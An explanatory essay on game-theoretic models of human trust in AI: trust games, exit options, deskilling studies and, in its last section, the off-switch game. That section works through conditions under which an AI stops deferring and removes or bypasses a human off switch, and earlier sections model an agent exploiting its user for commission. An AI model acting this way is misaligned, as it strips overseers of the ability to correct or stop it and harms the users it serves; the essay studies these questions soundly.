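# Trust games between humans and AI systems when one side can leave

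## The trust game, and what it means to rely on an AI

In a trust game, one player chooses whether to make herself vulnerable to another, who then chooses whether to cooperate or exploit her. "Game" here has its meaning from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Economists use trust games to study dealings in which one side has to go first, such as when a buyer pays before the goods arrive or an employer hands over a task that she cannot watch. Researchers now apply the same games to dealings between people and AI systems. A person decides whether to depend on the system, and the system can then serve her or gain at her expense. In most versions, at least one side can leave.

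The models differ mainly in what they assume about the AI. In some, it shares people's goals but is unsure what they are, while in others its goals are unknown. Some assume that it gains whenever people keep using it, and some that it is so much stronger than people that leaving offers them little protection. These assumptions largely determine the conclusions, and they are easiest to see by comparison with the simplest case, a game with two moves.

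### The game and its solution

Suppose a shop owner could let an AI agent, a system that acts on her behalf, order stock with the shop's money. She moves first and can either exit, by continuing to order stock herself, or trust the agent. If she trusts it, the agent can either cooperate by buying what the shop needs or exploit her, for example by steering orders to a supplier that pays the agent's developer a commission.

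```
Human
 ├── exit ───────────────────────── (0, 0)
 └── trust ─── AI
                ├── cooperate ───── (2, 2)
                └── exploit ─────── (−4, 5)
```

The first number in each pair is the human's payoff and the second is the AI's. A player is whoever or whatever makes the choices and has the payoffs, and a payoff records how good an outcome is by that player's own standard. An outcome may be money, winning or feeling guilty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry points out, but the theory uses only the players' evaluations of it. Only comparisons within one player's numbers are meaningful, so the human's 2 and the AI's 2 do not stand for equal amounts of anything.

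The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021), a study of trust between people and robots, lists four conditions that economists commonly require of a trust game. The first player must end up worse off if she misplaces her trust than if she withholds it (−4 versus 0), and better off if she places it well (2 versus 0). The second player must gain more by exploiting her trust than by cooperating (5 versus 2), or it would have no temptation to exploit. It must also prefer cooperating to not being trusted (2 versus 0).

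Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working from the last move to the first. If the owner trusts the AI, it will exploit her, because that gives it 5 instead of 2. The owner can predict this, so she is choosing between −4 and 0, and she exits. Both players end with 0, although both would have preferred (2, 2). A promise from the AI would not change this, because exploiting her would still give it more when the time came to keep the promise. The AI would do better if it could make exploitation impossible for itself, because the owner would then trust it and it would get 2 instead of 0.

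A strategy is a player's complete plan, including moves for situations that never arise. In the solution, the AI's strategy is to exploit the owner if she trusts it, although she doesn't. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The owner would lose 4 by switching to trust. The AI would gain nothing by switching to cooperation, because she has already left. In sequential games, each strategy must also be the best one at every later point in the game. The AI's strategy meets this requirement because cooperating after the owner trusts it would lower its payoff by 3.

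This analysis assumes that the owner knows the AI's payoffs, but often she won't. Game theorists then treat the AI's type as a hidden characteristic, and she assigns a probability to each possible type. Say the agent is either aligned, in which case exploiting is worth less than 2 to it and it cooperates, or misaligned, with the payoffs in the tree. If the probability that it is aligned is *p*, trusting gives her 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, or 6*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds. This threshold rises with the possible loss. If she stood to lose 20 instead of 4, she would need to be about 91 percent sure that the AI is aligned. The rule that one should trust when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss comes from a 1990 model by the sociologist James Coleman, which *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) presents alongside the two-move game.

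### Where the game comes from and how people play it

The economist David Kreps introduced the two-move game under the name "trust game" in a 1990 book chapter, *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. The first player chooses whether to trust the second, who can then honour or abuse that trust. James recounts that when the game is played once, the second player has a reason to abuse trust, so the first has a reason to withhold it. Kreps was interested in what happens when the players are likely to meet again, which makes a reputation for honouring trust worth having. How much this discourages abuse depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one.

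Most laboratory work descends from the investment game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995), where players choose sums of money instead of yes or no. Two anonymous players each receive $10. The first may send any part of hers to the second, the experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the second decides how much to return. Sending nothing is equivalent to exit. The design rules out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, so a second player who cares only about money keeps everything, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing.

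Almost nobody played that way. *Gender and Culture* (Croson and Buchan, 1999) reports the main 1995 figures. Of the 32 first movers, 30 sent something. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, an average loss of about 50 cents. Returns varied widely. According to EconPort's handbook page *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partners had sent. Five first movers sent the whole $10.

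Berg and her colleagues then ran the game again with new players, who first saw a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. Although the summary showed many cases of broken trust, the average amount sent barely changed, at $5.36. The average return rose to $6.46, so senders now made a profit on average, though the change was only weakly significant. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, regard the loss in the first treatment as the more typical result, since many later experiments repeated it. The willingness to send money is not limited to Minnesota undergraduates. When Croson and Buchan had students play in China, Japan, Korea and the United States, the first movers sent about two thirds of their money on average, and only three sent nothing.

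These results count against a prediction that assumes players use backward induction and care only about their own money. A student who would feel guilty about keeping a stranger's $15 may do best to return some of it, because the experimenter's payoffs don't include guilt. Razin and Feigh list guilt among the possible explanations, along with moral norms, a dislike of unequal outcomes and the habit of repaying kindness. An AI may or may not have such motives, so the human results are a poor guide to what it will do as the second mover.

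### The prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game

The best-known game about cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which grew out of an experiment in early 1950. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, describes both players as deciding at the same moment whether to cooperate. With numbers like those above, each player would get 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both exploited, while a lone exploiter would get 5 and leave the other with −4. Each player can be exploited, and each is tempted to exploit because doing so brings a higher payoff whatever the other does.

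In the trust game, the AI is the only player tempted to cheat, and the risk falls entirely on the human, who would trust the AI if she could be sure of it. Changing the AI's incentives is therefore enough to secure cooperation, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both sides' incentives have to change. This is presumably why so many proposals focus on the AI. People also act differently in the two games, and *Trust Versus Rationality* cites this as evidence that they see trusting more as a matter of morality and social obligation than of gain and loss.

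The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised in 1981, gives the players repeated chances to stop. Two piles of coins, say 4 and 1, lie in front of Alice. She can take the larger pile and leave Bob the smaller, or push both to Bob, which doubles them to 8 and 2 and gives him the same choice. If the game ends after Bob's first turn, with the larger pile going to Alice if he pushes, it is a trust game. Bob can take 8, or push and get 4. Alice foresees that he will take and leave her 2, so she stops at once with 4, although she would get 16 if they both pushed. In theory, a longer game ends the same way, because whoever moves last will take, so the player before will take first, and so on back to the first move. Real players usually push several times before somebody takes.

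### Trust and reliance

Someone who totals an invoice on a pocket calculator without checking also takes a risk, gaining if the sum is right and losing if it is wrong. If those results are worth 2 and −4, the earlier arithmetic still applies, and the calculator is worth using when the chance of a right answer is above two thirds. But a calculator has no motives and gains nothing from a wrong answer. Its error rate depends on its circuits and battery, not on how much money is at stake. Using it this way is reliance, which means acting in a way that benefits the user only if the thing performs, whatever the user believes about its motives.

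The purchasing agent is different because it has 5 to gain. How likely it is to perform depends partly on that gain, which can change from one order to the next. A hundred sound orders worth $20 each are decent evidence that the agent is competent, but much weaker evidence that it will perform on a $20,000 order if the reward for exploitation grows with order size. A good test record is therefore a better reason to rely on a calculator than to trust an agent.

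Philosophers tend to distinguish trust from mere reliance by asking what kind of complaint is justified when things go wrong. Most take trust to be reliance plus something else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, but they disagree about what that is. Annette Baier's influential answer was goodwill. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner, but only someone whose goodwill she relied on can betray her. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this idea to machines, arguing that an AI system has no goodwill towards a patient and so does not seem a proper object of the trust a patient places in a doctor. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, whereas a robot merely malfunctions or falls short of inflated expectations.

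That seems right about most robots. It is less convincing for a system that does better by misleading its user, as in the trust game, and there is no settled view on how to classify such systems. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) finds that AI safety researchers disagree about whether to treat the systems they build as persons. The paper holds that honesty has a place where people treat an AI as a fit object of trust, as Amanda Askell and her co-authors propose for Anthropic's model Claude. It also questions whether a mere tool can have the commitments and obligations that trustworthiness would need.

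Trust in game theory requires much less than trust in Baier's sense. In a game tree, "trust" is the name of a move, and a player can make it while thinking very badly of the other side. The closest philosophical accounts hold that people trust someone whenever they judge the risk of relying on that person to be low, and critics object that such accounts cannot distinguish trust from reliance. Russell Hardin's account requires a little more, since his trustworthy person takes the other's interests into account because he has his own interest in keeping the relationship going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that they will stay and he can daydream about them. His conduct is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

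There is some evidence that ordinary people feel the difference. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser compared a gamble decided by chance with an otherwise identical one decided by another person, and found that people demand better odds when a person decides. The gap was 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil and 30 to 40 percent in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, according to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*. The money at risk was the same in both, so something else made the players warier, which the researchers call betrayal aversion.

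Incentives that make an AI safe to rely on can also remove the vulnerability that gives trust its meaning. *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001) considers a contract under which the first player monitors the second and a third party punishes exploitation. In the running example, a penalty above 3 makes cooperation the AI's best move, and the owner will go ahead if monitoring reduces her payoff by less than 2. She is then no longer vulnerable, which hardly matters if she only wants her stock ordered, but it limits what the arrangement proves. If an AI cooperates because of a penalty, its user has good reason to rely on it while the penalty lasts, but no reason yet to think well of its motives.

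### Whether an AI is a player

In formal game theory, a player needs strategies and payoffs but does not have to be human. The New Palgrave, a dictionary of economics, counts computers, animals and even plants among possible players. Plants do not deliberate, but biologists can still assign them payoffs, because plants whose "strategies" have higher payoffs leave more descendants.

To be the second player in a trust game, an AI must meet two conditions, at least roughly. First, its choices must fit a ranking of outcomes that stays the same between the human's decision and its own, and when the situation is reworded. A chatbot that cooperates or exploits depending on how a request is phrased fails this condition, and the 5 in the tree doesn't describe anything about it. Second, the AI must respond to incentives, so if its payoff for exploiting drops from 5 to 1, it should switch to cooperating.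 A calculator fails this condition. Neither condition requires consciousness or feeling. Both are matters of degree and can be tested by experiment, and a system may well meet them in one kind of task and fail them in another.

Razin and Feigh allow the robot's payoffs to stand for what its owner, manufacturer, designer or insurer gets. In their example, a driver who hands over control to a self-driving car gains 50 if the car performs and loses 100 if it fails. The car's side gains 30 from success and loses 50 from failure, through lost sales and reputation. It has no incentive to fail the driver, so this is not a trust game by the four conditions above, and by backward induction the driver should hand over control. The remaining question is whether the car can drive. The shop's purchasing agent is different because its developer earns the commission. In that case, the developer may be the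 true second player, acting through the agent.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, raises a more basic objection. Classical game theory assumes that all players have the same kind of psychology, based on beliefs and desires. Hila argues that this assumption cannot extend to people and AI systems, because they think differently and know different things. The problem is worse when each side has to estimate the other's beliefs, including the other's beliefs about its own, because each then needs a model of a mind unlike its own.

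The usual reply is that payoffs summarise behaviour and are not claims about minds. Writing 5 above 2 just means that the system would exploit if it had the chance. Many economists read human payoffs this way too, and on that reading payoffs mean the same thing for the plant, the student and the language model. But Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices cannot define payoffs in game theory, and that the idea of reading payoffs off from experiments is misleading. The running example shows why one might doubt the reply. The owner exits, so the AI never moves and there is no behaviour to summarise. The 5 is a claim about what the AI would do in a situation that did not arise, and supporting it requires evidence from other situations and some reason to think that the AI's dispositions carry over.

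How much Hila's objection matters depends on the game. In the two-move version, the AI moves last and can see that the owner has trusted it, so it doesn't need to model her mind. She has to predict only one choice, and a reliable record of similar choices would help her do so whether or not anything like a desire produced them. The assumption of similar minds matters more when the AI also has to predict her choices, for instance when it holds back today because it expects that she would otherwise leave tomorrow.

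## What an exit option changes

In the two-move game, the owner can leave only before she trusts the agent. This protects her but gives the agent no reason to behave better, so both sides miss the (2, 2) outcome they would prefer. An exit option, meaning a move that ends or declines the interaction, can do more than protect her if she can use it later. Its effect depends on when it can be used, who holds it, and what each side gets after an exit, which game theorists call the outside option.

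The owner might be able to leave before trusting the agent, after seeing what it has done, or between orders. The agent's developer may be able to leave too. If it can close the service the day after collecting a large commission, the owner's threat to leave is worthless because the service will already be gone. Both outside options are 0 in the running example, but they need not be. Hers is the value of ordering stock herself, which is lower if she has forgotten how. The agent's is 0 because it is assumed to have no other customers, so a popular agent's would be higher.

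### Leaving after a bad order

Suppose the owner can see what the agent has ordered before the goods arrive. She can let the order stand, or cancel it and drop the agent. Cancelling saves her a little money and costs the developer most of its commission.

```
Human
 ├── exit ───────────────────────── (0, 0)
 └── trust ─── AI
                ├── cooperate ───── (2, 2)
                └── exploit ─── Human
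                                 ├── leave ─── (−3, 1)
                                 └── stay ──── (−4, 5)
```

Backward induction now starts with her second decision. If the agent has exploited her, leaving gives her −3 and staying gives her −4, so she leaves. The agent can therefore expect 1 from exploiting her and 2 from cooperating, so it cooperates. She foresees this and trusts the agent, and both get 2. Her threat to leave is credible, meaning she would prefer to carry it out if the agent exploited her, so she never has to. If few customers leave a service, that is only weak evidence that their right to leave is unimportant, because few would also leave if the threat were effective.

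If a cancellation fee changes the payoffs from leaving to (−5, 1), a user whom the agent has exploited would rather accept the bad order than pay to leave. Her threat to leave is therefore not credible, and the agent would exploit her if she trusted it. She declines to trust it, and both get 0. Although nobody ends up paying the fee, it leaves each side 2 worse off, so a developer in this position would do better to abolish it.

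A credible threat to leave can still fail if leaving doesn't hurt the agent enough. If the developer kept 3 after a cancellation, the agent would exploit the user even knowing that she would leave. The agent must also expect her to leave. If it thinks she will do so with probability *q*, exploiting her is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*, which is less than the 2 from cooperating only when *q* is above three quarters. *q* is lower if the agent doubts that she would notice a bad order or bother to cancel, and higher if she has a reputation for bad temper. People in experiments sometimes carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off, and an agent that expected this of her might cooperate even if she would be worse off leaving than staying.

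### Leaving between rounds

If the owner places an order every week, she can respond to a betrayal by refusing to place the next one, even if she couldn't react in time to stop it. Suppose she trusts the agent until it first exploits her, and after that she leaves for good. Let *d* be the agent's discount factor, the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one. If it always cooperates, it gets 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*). If it exploits her, it gets 5 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, which means *d* ≥ 3/5.

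The threshold rises if the agent has somewhere else to go. Suppose it earns 1 a round from other work after she leaves. Exploiting her now brings 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), and *d* must be at least 3/4. In general, let *S* be the agent's gain from exploiting her, *T* its gain from a round of cooperation, and *s* what it gets per round after she has left. It cooperates when

*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

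Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *d*(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With *S* = 5 and *T* = 2, the formula gives a threshold of 3/5 when *s* is 0 and 3/4 when *s* is 1. When *s* reaches 2 the threshold is 1, so losing her won't deter any agent that discounts the future at all. If one unusually large order offered the agent 20 instead of 5, with later orders back to normal, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to resist. The threat of exit is therefore a better defence against regular skimming than against a single big theft, which gives her a reason to keep orders small.

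Even a patient agent can fall short of the threshold, because the discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If there is a 50% chance that the developer will withdraw the agent before the next order, *d* is at most 1/2, and the agent exploits her. If both sides know which order will be the last, cooperation unravels backward from that order, as in the centipede game.

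She may not stay away, however. Her threat to leave is credible as long as she expects the agent to exploit her again, because leaving gives her 0 instead of −4. But both sides would be better off returning to (2, 2), and the developer will presumably apologise and promise a fix. If she comes back at once, the agent has lost nothing. If she stays away for one round, it has gained 3 and lost at most 2. An absence of two rounds deters it only if *d* is at least about 0.82. The threshold of 3/5 therefore applies to the most favourable case, in which she never comes back.

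### When the alternative gets worse

Suppose the owner lets her human buyer go, loses touch with her suppliers and keeps her sales records in a format that only the agent can read. If her outside option falls to −5, she will use the agent even when she is certain that it will exploit her, because −4 is better than −5. In a repeated game, it can exploit her every week, whatever its discount factor, because she has no credible threat. Judging by her orders alone, she would look like a satisfied customer, even though she relies on the agent without trusting it in any ordinary sense.

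Dependence affects her choices well before that point. When she was unsure whether the agent was aligned, trusting it was worth 6*p* − 4 on average, where *p* is the probability that it is. If her outside option is worth *w*, she trusts the agent when *p* is at least (4 + *w*)/6. This threshold is two thirds when *w* is 0, one half when *w* is −1 and only one sixth when *w* is −3. So growing use of an AI system may mean that people have more confidence in it, or just that their alternatives have become worse.

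Alternatives can get worse for many reasons, including everyone else's adoption of the same system, and researchers have begun to measure one of them, the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the adjustments missed, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent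 looking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations beforehand and 27.2 percent after the tool was removed, which is not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the tool and showed no significant change afterwards, although several of them did few examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and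 colleagues measured their unaided work, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to leave, because it measured how doctors worked after they had stopped using the tool.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, though over a much shorter time. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57 percent of the last three problems, against 74 percent for people who had worked alone from the start. That gap is probably too large, because the rule for excluding weak participants removed more of them from the group without AI. In a second experiment, which excluded people based on a test taken beforehand,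 the figures were 71 and 77 percent. The 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65 percent, but they had chosen to use the assistant that way, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. Nobody was paid for correct answers, and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

People may also misjudge how far their alternative has declined. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone. An owner who judged her buying skills by the shop's results with the agent would make the same error and overestimate the strength of her threat to leave.

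These losses are real in the short run, but none is nearly large enough to trap anyone. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI can still perform a colonoscopy. The owner would probably have to lose her suppliers and her records, as well as some of her skill, for her outside option to fall to −5.

### Exit, punishment and complaint

When a firm or other organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and noticed that exit can undermine voice. The Nigerian railways did not improve when lorries began to compete with them, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the ones who switched. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing these customers did little harm to the managers.

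In the running example, a complaint doesn't change any of the payoffs by itself. It can still help if the bad order was a mistake, because it lets the developer know what to fix, whereas a customer might cancel her account for almost any reason. It can also help if a regulator is listening. But if the agent exploits the customer because exploitation is profitable, and she cannot leave, her complaint gives the developer no reason to change anything.

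Punishment lowers the other side's payoff and usually the punisher's too. Suppose the owner could respond to a bad order with a lawsuit that lowered her payoff by 1 and the developer's by 4. The result would be (−5, 1), the same as leaving with a cancellation fee, and the threat would be no more credible. Threats to leave are more often credible because leaving usually stops a loss instead of adding one. But leaving can't push the agent below its outside option. If the agent can earn 2 a round elsewhere, losing the owner won't deter it, while a large enough fine would. Switching an AI off ends the interaction, as leaving does, but it may also take away whatever the AI could have earned elsewhere.

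Punishment is weaker when the wrongdoer can leave. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player may plan to answer exploitation with several rounds of exploitation in return, but the other can exploit once and leave before the response comes. Exit similarly limits the strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, which let one player force a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. Such strategies can balance a generous round now with a harsh one later. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proves that once the other player can leave after any round, a relation holds against every opponent only if it already holds on average within each round, because a player who dislikes the later correction can leave before it arrives.

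A player can still enforce some relations between her total payoff and her partner's when the partner can leave. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual exploitation gives each 1, and a lone exploiter gets 5 while the other gets 0. If she always cooperates, twice her total plus three times her partner's equals 15 times the number of rounds, whether he cooperates (6 + 9) or exploits her (0 + 15) in any given round. But every relation she can still enforce in this game depends on the number of rounds, and the partner can end the game whenever he likes. By the same reasoning, an AI could not count on recovering later what it had given up today if the person could leave in between.

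### Prisoner's dilemmas with exit

Most of the formal work on exit concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can exploit the other. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) describes the usual version, in which either player can call the game off and both then get a payoff between those for mutual exploitation and mutual cooperation. According to *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020), if players play once and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the only stable outcome is that everybody exits, which is also the solution of the two-move trust game. Cooperation can survive in other settings, such as networks where players meet only their neighbours, but often as part of a cycle. Exploiters displace cooperators, players who exit displace the exploiters, who do badly against each other, and cooperators return once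 few exploiters are left.

*Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game* (Orbell and Dawes, 1993) compared laboratory prisoner's dilemmas that people could decline with ones they had to play. The option to decline raised total earnings and improved the position of those who intended to cooperate relative to those who did not. The cooperators were more willing to play, so they met each other more often, though they were no better at recognising cheats. One explanation for their willingness is that people expect others to behave as they would themselves.

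If that is right, the benefit may not carry over to trust games with AI systems. A cooperative person who expects an AI to be like herself will rely on it more quickly, but her good intentions don't affect which AI she meets. In the prisoner's dilemma, her willingness to play helps because the others who choose to play are also disproportionately cooperative, but a commercial AI system is normally available to everyone, whatever its intentions.

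*Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (2014) reports experiments in which cooperators left their groups no more often than defectors. These results did not support the worry that, when people can leave a group, cooperators will leave first because the others are exploiting them. The paper derives that prediction from the assumption that players care only about money.

A more serious objection is that easy exit also helps exploiters. A borrower can default and move to another city, and a worker can shirk and then quit. *Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2006) models a large population whose members meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma, and then decide whether to stay together. Anyone who leaves gets a new partner who knows nothing of the past. The paper proves that no equilibrium exists in which everyone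 uses a strategy that cooperates from the first round. If everyone did, a player could earn the highest possible payoff every time by exploiting each new partner once and leaving.

The running example has the same problem. If new customers trust the agent immediately, it can take 5 from each and move on, which beats cooperating for 2 a round at any discount factor. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara find that cooperation can survive if new partners begin with trust-building periods, rounds in which they don't cooperate. If each new customer holds back for one round, in which both sides get 0, an agent that exploits and moves on gets 5 every second round, which still averages 2.5. If customers hold back for two rounds, it averages about 1.67, and a sufficiently patient agent does better to stay and cooperate. The required discount factor is about 0.82, the same as when a single customer stayed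 away for two rounds, because the agent loses two rounds of cooperation in both cases.

Their general condition has the same form as the threshold (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*), where *s* is now what an exploiter can expect from starting again. Trust-building works by lowering *s*, but it has the serious drawback that honest partners have to go through it too. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a mixed population, in which some players begin to cooperate a round earlier than others, can sometimes be stable and earn more on average. Information about the past would also help. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, partners who have reached the cooperative stage can give each other a letter, which shortens the wary period with the next partner even though nobody can verify what it says.

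The option to leave may still favour cooperation on balance. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies evolved over time, with and without the option to leave. The option rules out full cooperation from the first round, but average cooperation was 42 percent higher with it. The exact figure depends on the range of payoffs they chose, but cooperation was at least as high with the option for every combination of payoffs they tried. This is partly because cooperative players stay together, so anyone looking for a new partner is more likely to meet players whom others have left.

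An exit option affects play only if partners differ from one another. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that if all players are perfectly rational and opting out yields no more than mutual defection, the option changes nothing, because the next partner will behave just like the last. A person who leaves one AI system for another built on the same model may gain little for much the same reason.

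Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, also find that an outside payoff, which is what a player gets alone, favours cooperation when it is neither too high nor too low. The running example suggests why. If the owner could get more than 2 on her own, she would never use the agent, and if she would get less than −4, she would never leave it. Her threat to leave can support cooperation only between those figures. Someone trying to flee a superintelligence might well get less than the lower figure.

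The AI can also be the side that can leave. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation, as a last resort, when a user is persistently abusive. This may cut short one exchange, but because the user can start a new conversation straight away, it gives a determined abuser little reason to behave better in the next one.

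## An AI that wants what people want but is unsure what that is

In the earlier games, the owner could always leave if she decided to. An AI that controlled enough of its own operation might be able to stop her. Researchers usually study this case by treating an off switch as the human's exit and letting the AI move first, so that it can remove the switch before she can use it. Whether it does so depends largely on what it wants. The most favourable assumption is that it wants exactly what she wants but doesn't know what that is.

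### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Suppose the shop's agent is considering a year-long contract with a new supplier. Signing it is worth *U* to the owner and switching the agent off is worth 0, so *U* is negative if the contract would hurt the shop. The owner knows *U* when she sees the contract, but she can't write down everything she wants in advance, so the agent can only assign probabilities to the possible values of *U*. The agent can sign at once without asking her, shut itself down, or defer, which means telling her its plan and waiting while she decides whether to allow the contract or switch the agent off.

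```
AI
 ├── act at once ───────────────── (U, U)
 ├── shut itself down ──────────── (0, 0)
 └── defer ─── Human
                ├── allow ──────── (U, U)
                └── switch off ─── (0, 0)
```

The payoffs in each pair are equal because the agent's only goal is her utility. The agent has no temptation like the payoff of 5 in the trust game, and the only danger is that it misjudges what she wants.

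Backward induction starts with her answer. Suppose she allows the contract whenever *U* is positive and switches the agent off whenever it is negative. Deferring then yields *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(*U*, 0), the larger of the two. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ E[*U*] and E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ 0.

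E is the average over the agent's probabilities. The left-hand side is the value of deferring, E[*U*] is the value of acting at once, and 0 is the value of shutting down. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is strictly better than both if the agent thinks *U* might be positive and might be negative.

Suppose the agent believes that *U* is 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the owner stops the contract in the bad cases. The difference of 1.8 is the average loss her veto prevents.

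The result depends on her answer being informative. If lightning shut the agent down 30 percent of the time regardless of *U*, staying exposed would be worth only 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, and the agent would do better to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human's decision to free information, which never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

Even an agent that is 99 percent sure that *U* is 4 still defers, because deferring is worth 3.96 and acting at once is worth 3.90. But the margin is only 0.06, so if the time the owner spends answering is worth more than that, the agent should sign without asking her. The safety of the arrangement then depends on the question taking almost none of her time.

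### A person who makes mistakes

Real supervisors sometimes block good plans and approve bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of deferring for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the AI may have about *U*. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in good and bad cases alike, deferring to her is worth

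2.8(1 − *e*) − 1.8*e* = 2.8 − 4.6*e*.

This falls to 1.0, the value of acting at once, when *e* is about 0.39. Above that, the agent signs without asking because it estimates that she would be worse off if she decided herself.

A more confident agent tolerates fewer mistakes from the human. If it thinks the contract is good with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7, acting is worth 3.5, and it stops deferring once *e* exceeds about 7 percent. If it is certain, it has nothing to learn from her, and any chance of a wrong refusal is enough to make it stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be a bad idea to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

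The kind of mistake the owner makes matters as much as the number. If she never blocks a good contract but approves every bad one, deferring to her is worth 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0, the same as acting without her approval, so the agent has no reason to remove the switch. If she catches every bad contract but also blocks more than about 64 percent of the good ones, the agent does better without her. An over-cautious owner can therefore lose her switch, while a careless one keeps it despite stopping no bad contracts.

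Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. The size of their errors depends on a number *β*, where 0 means perfect judgement and very large values mean that the answer is close to a coin toss. They also assume that the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that under these assumptions the AI defers exactly when

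|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*.

With *β* = 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the AI defers as long as the action's expected value lies between −2 and 2. If experience halves the standard deviation, the range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. An AI that keeps learning what people want will therefore defer less and less, unless the people's judgement improves as well. This is appropriate if what it has learned is correct, but if it has learned something wrong, people may no longer be able to switch it off by the time they find out.

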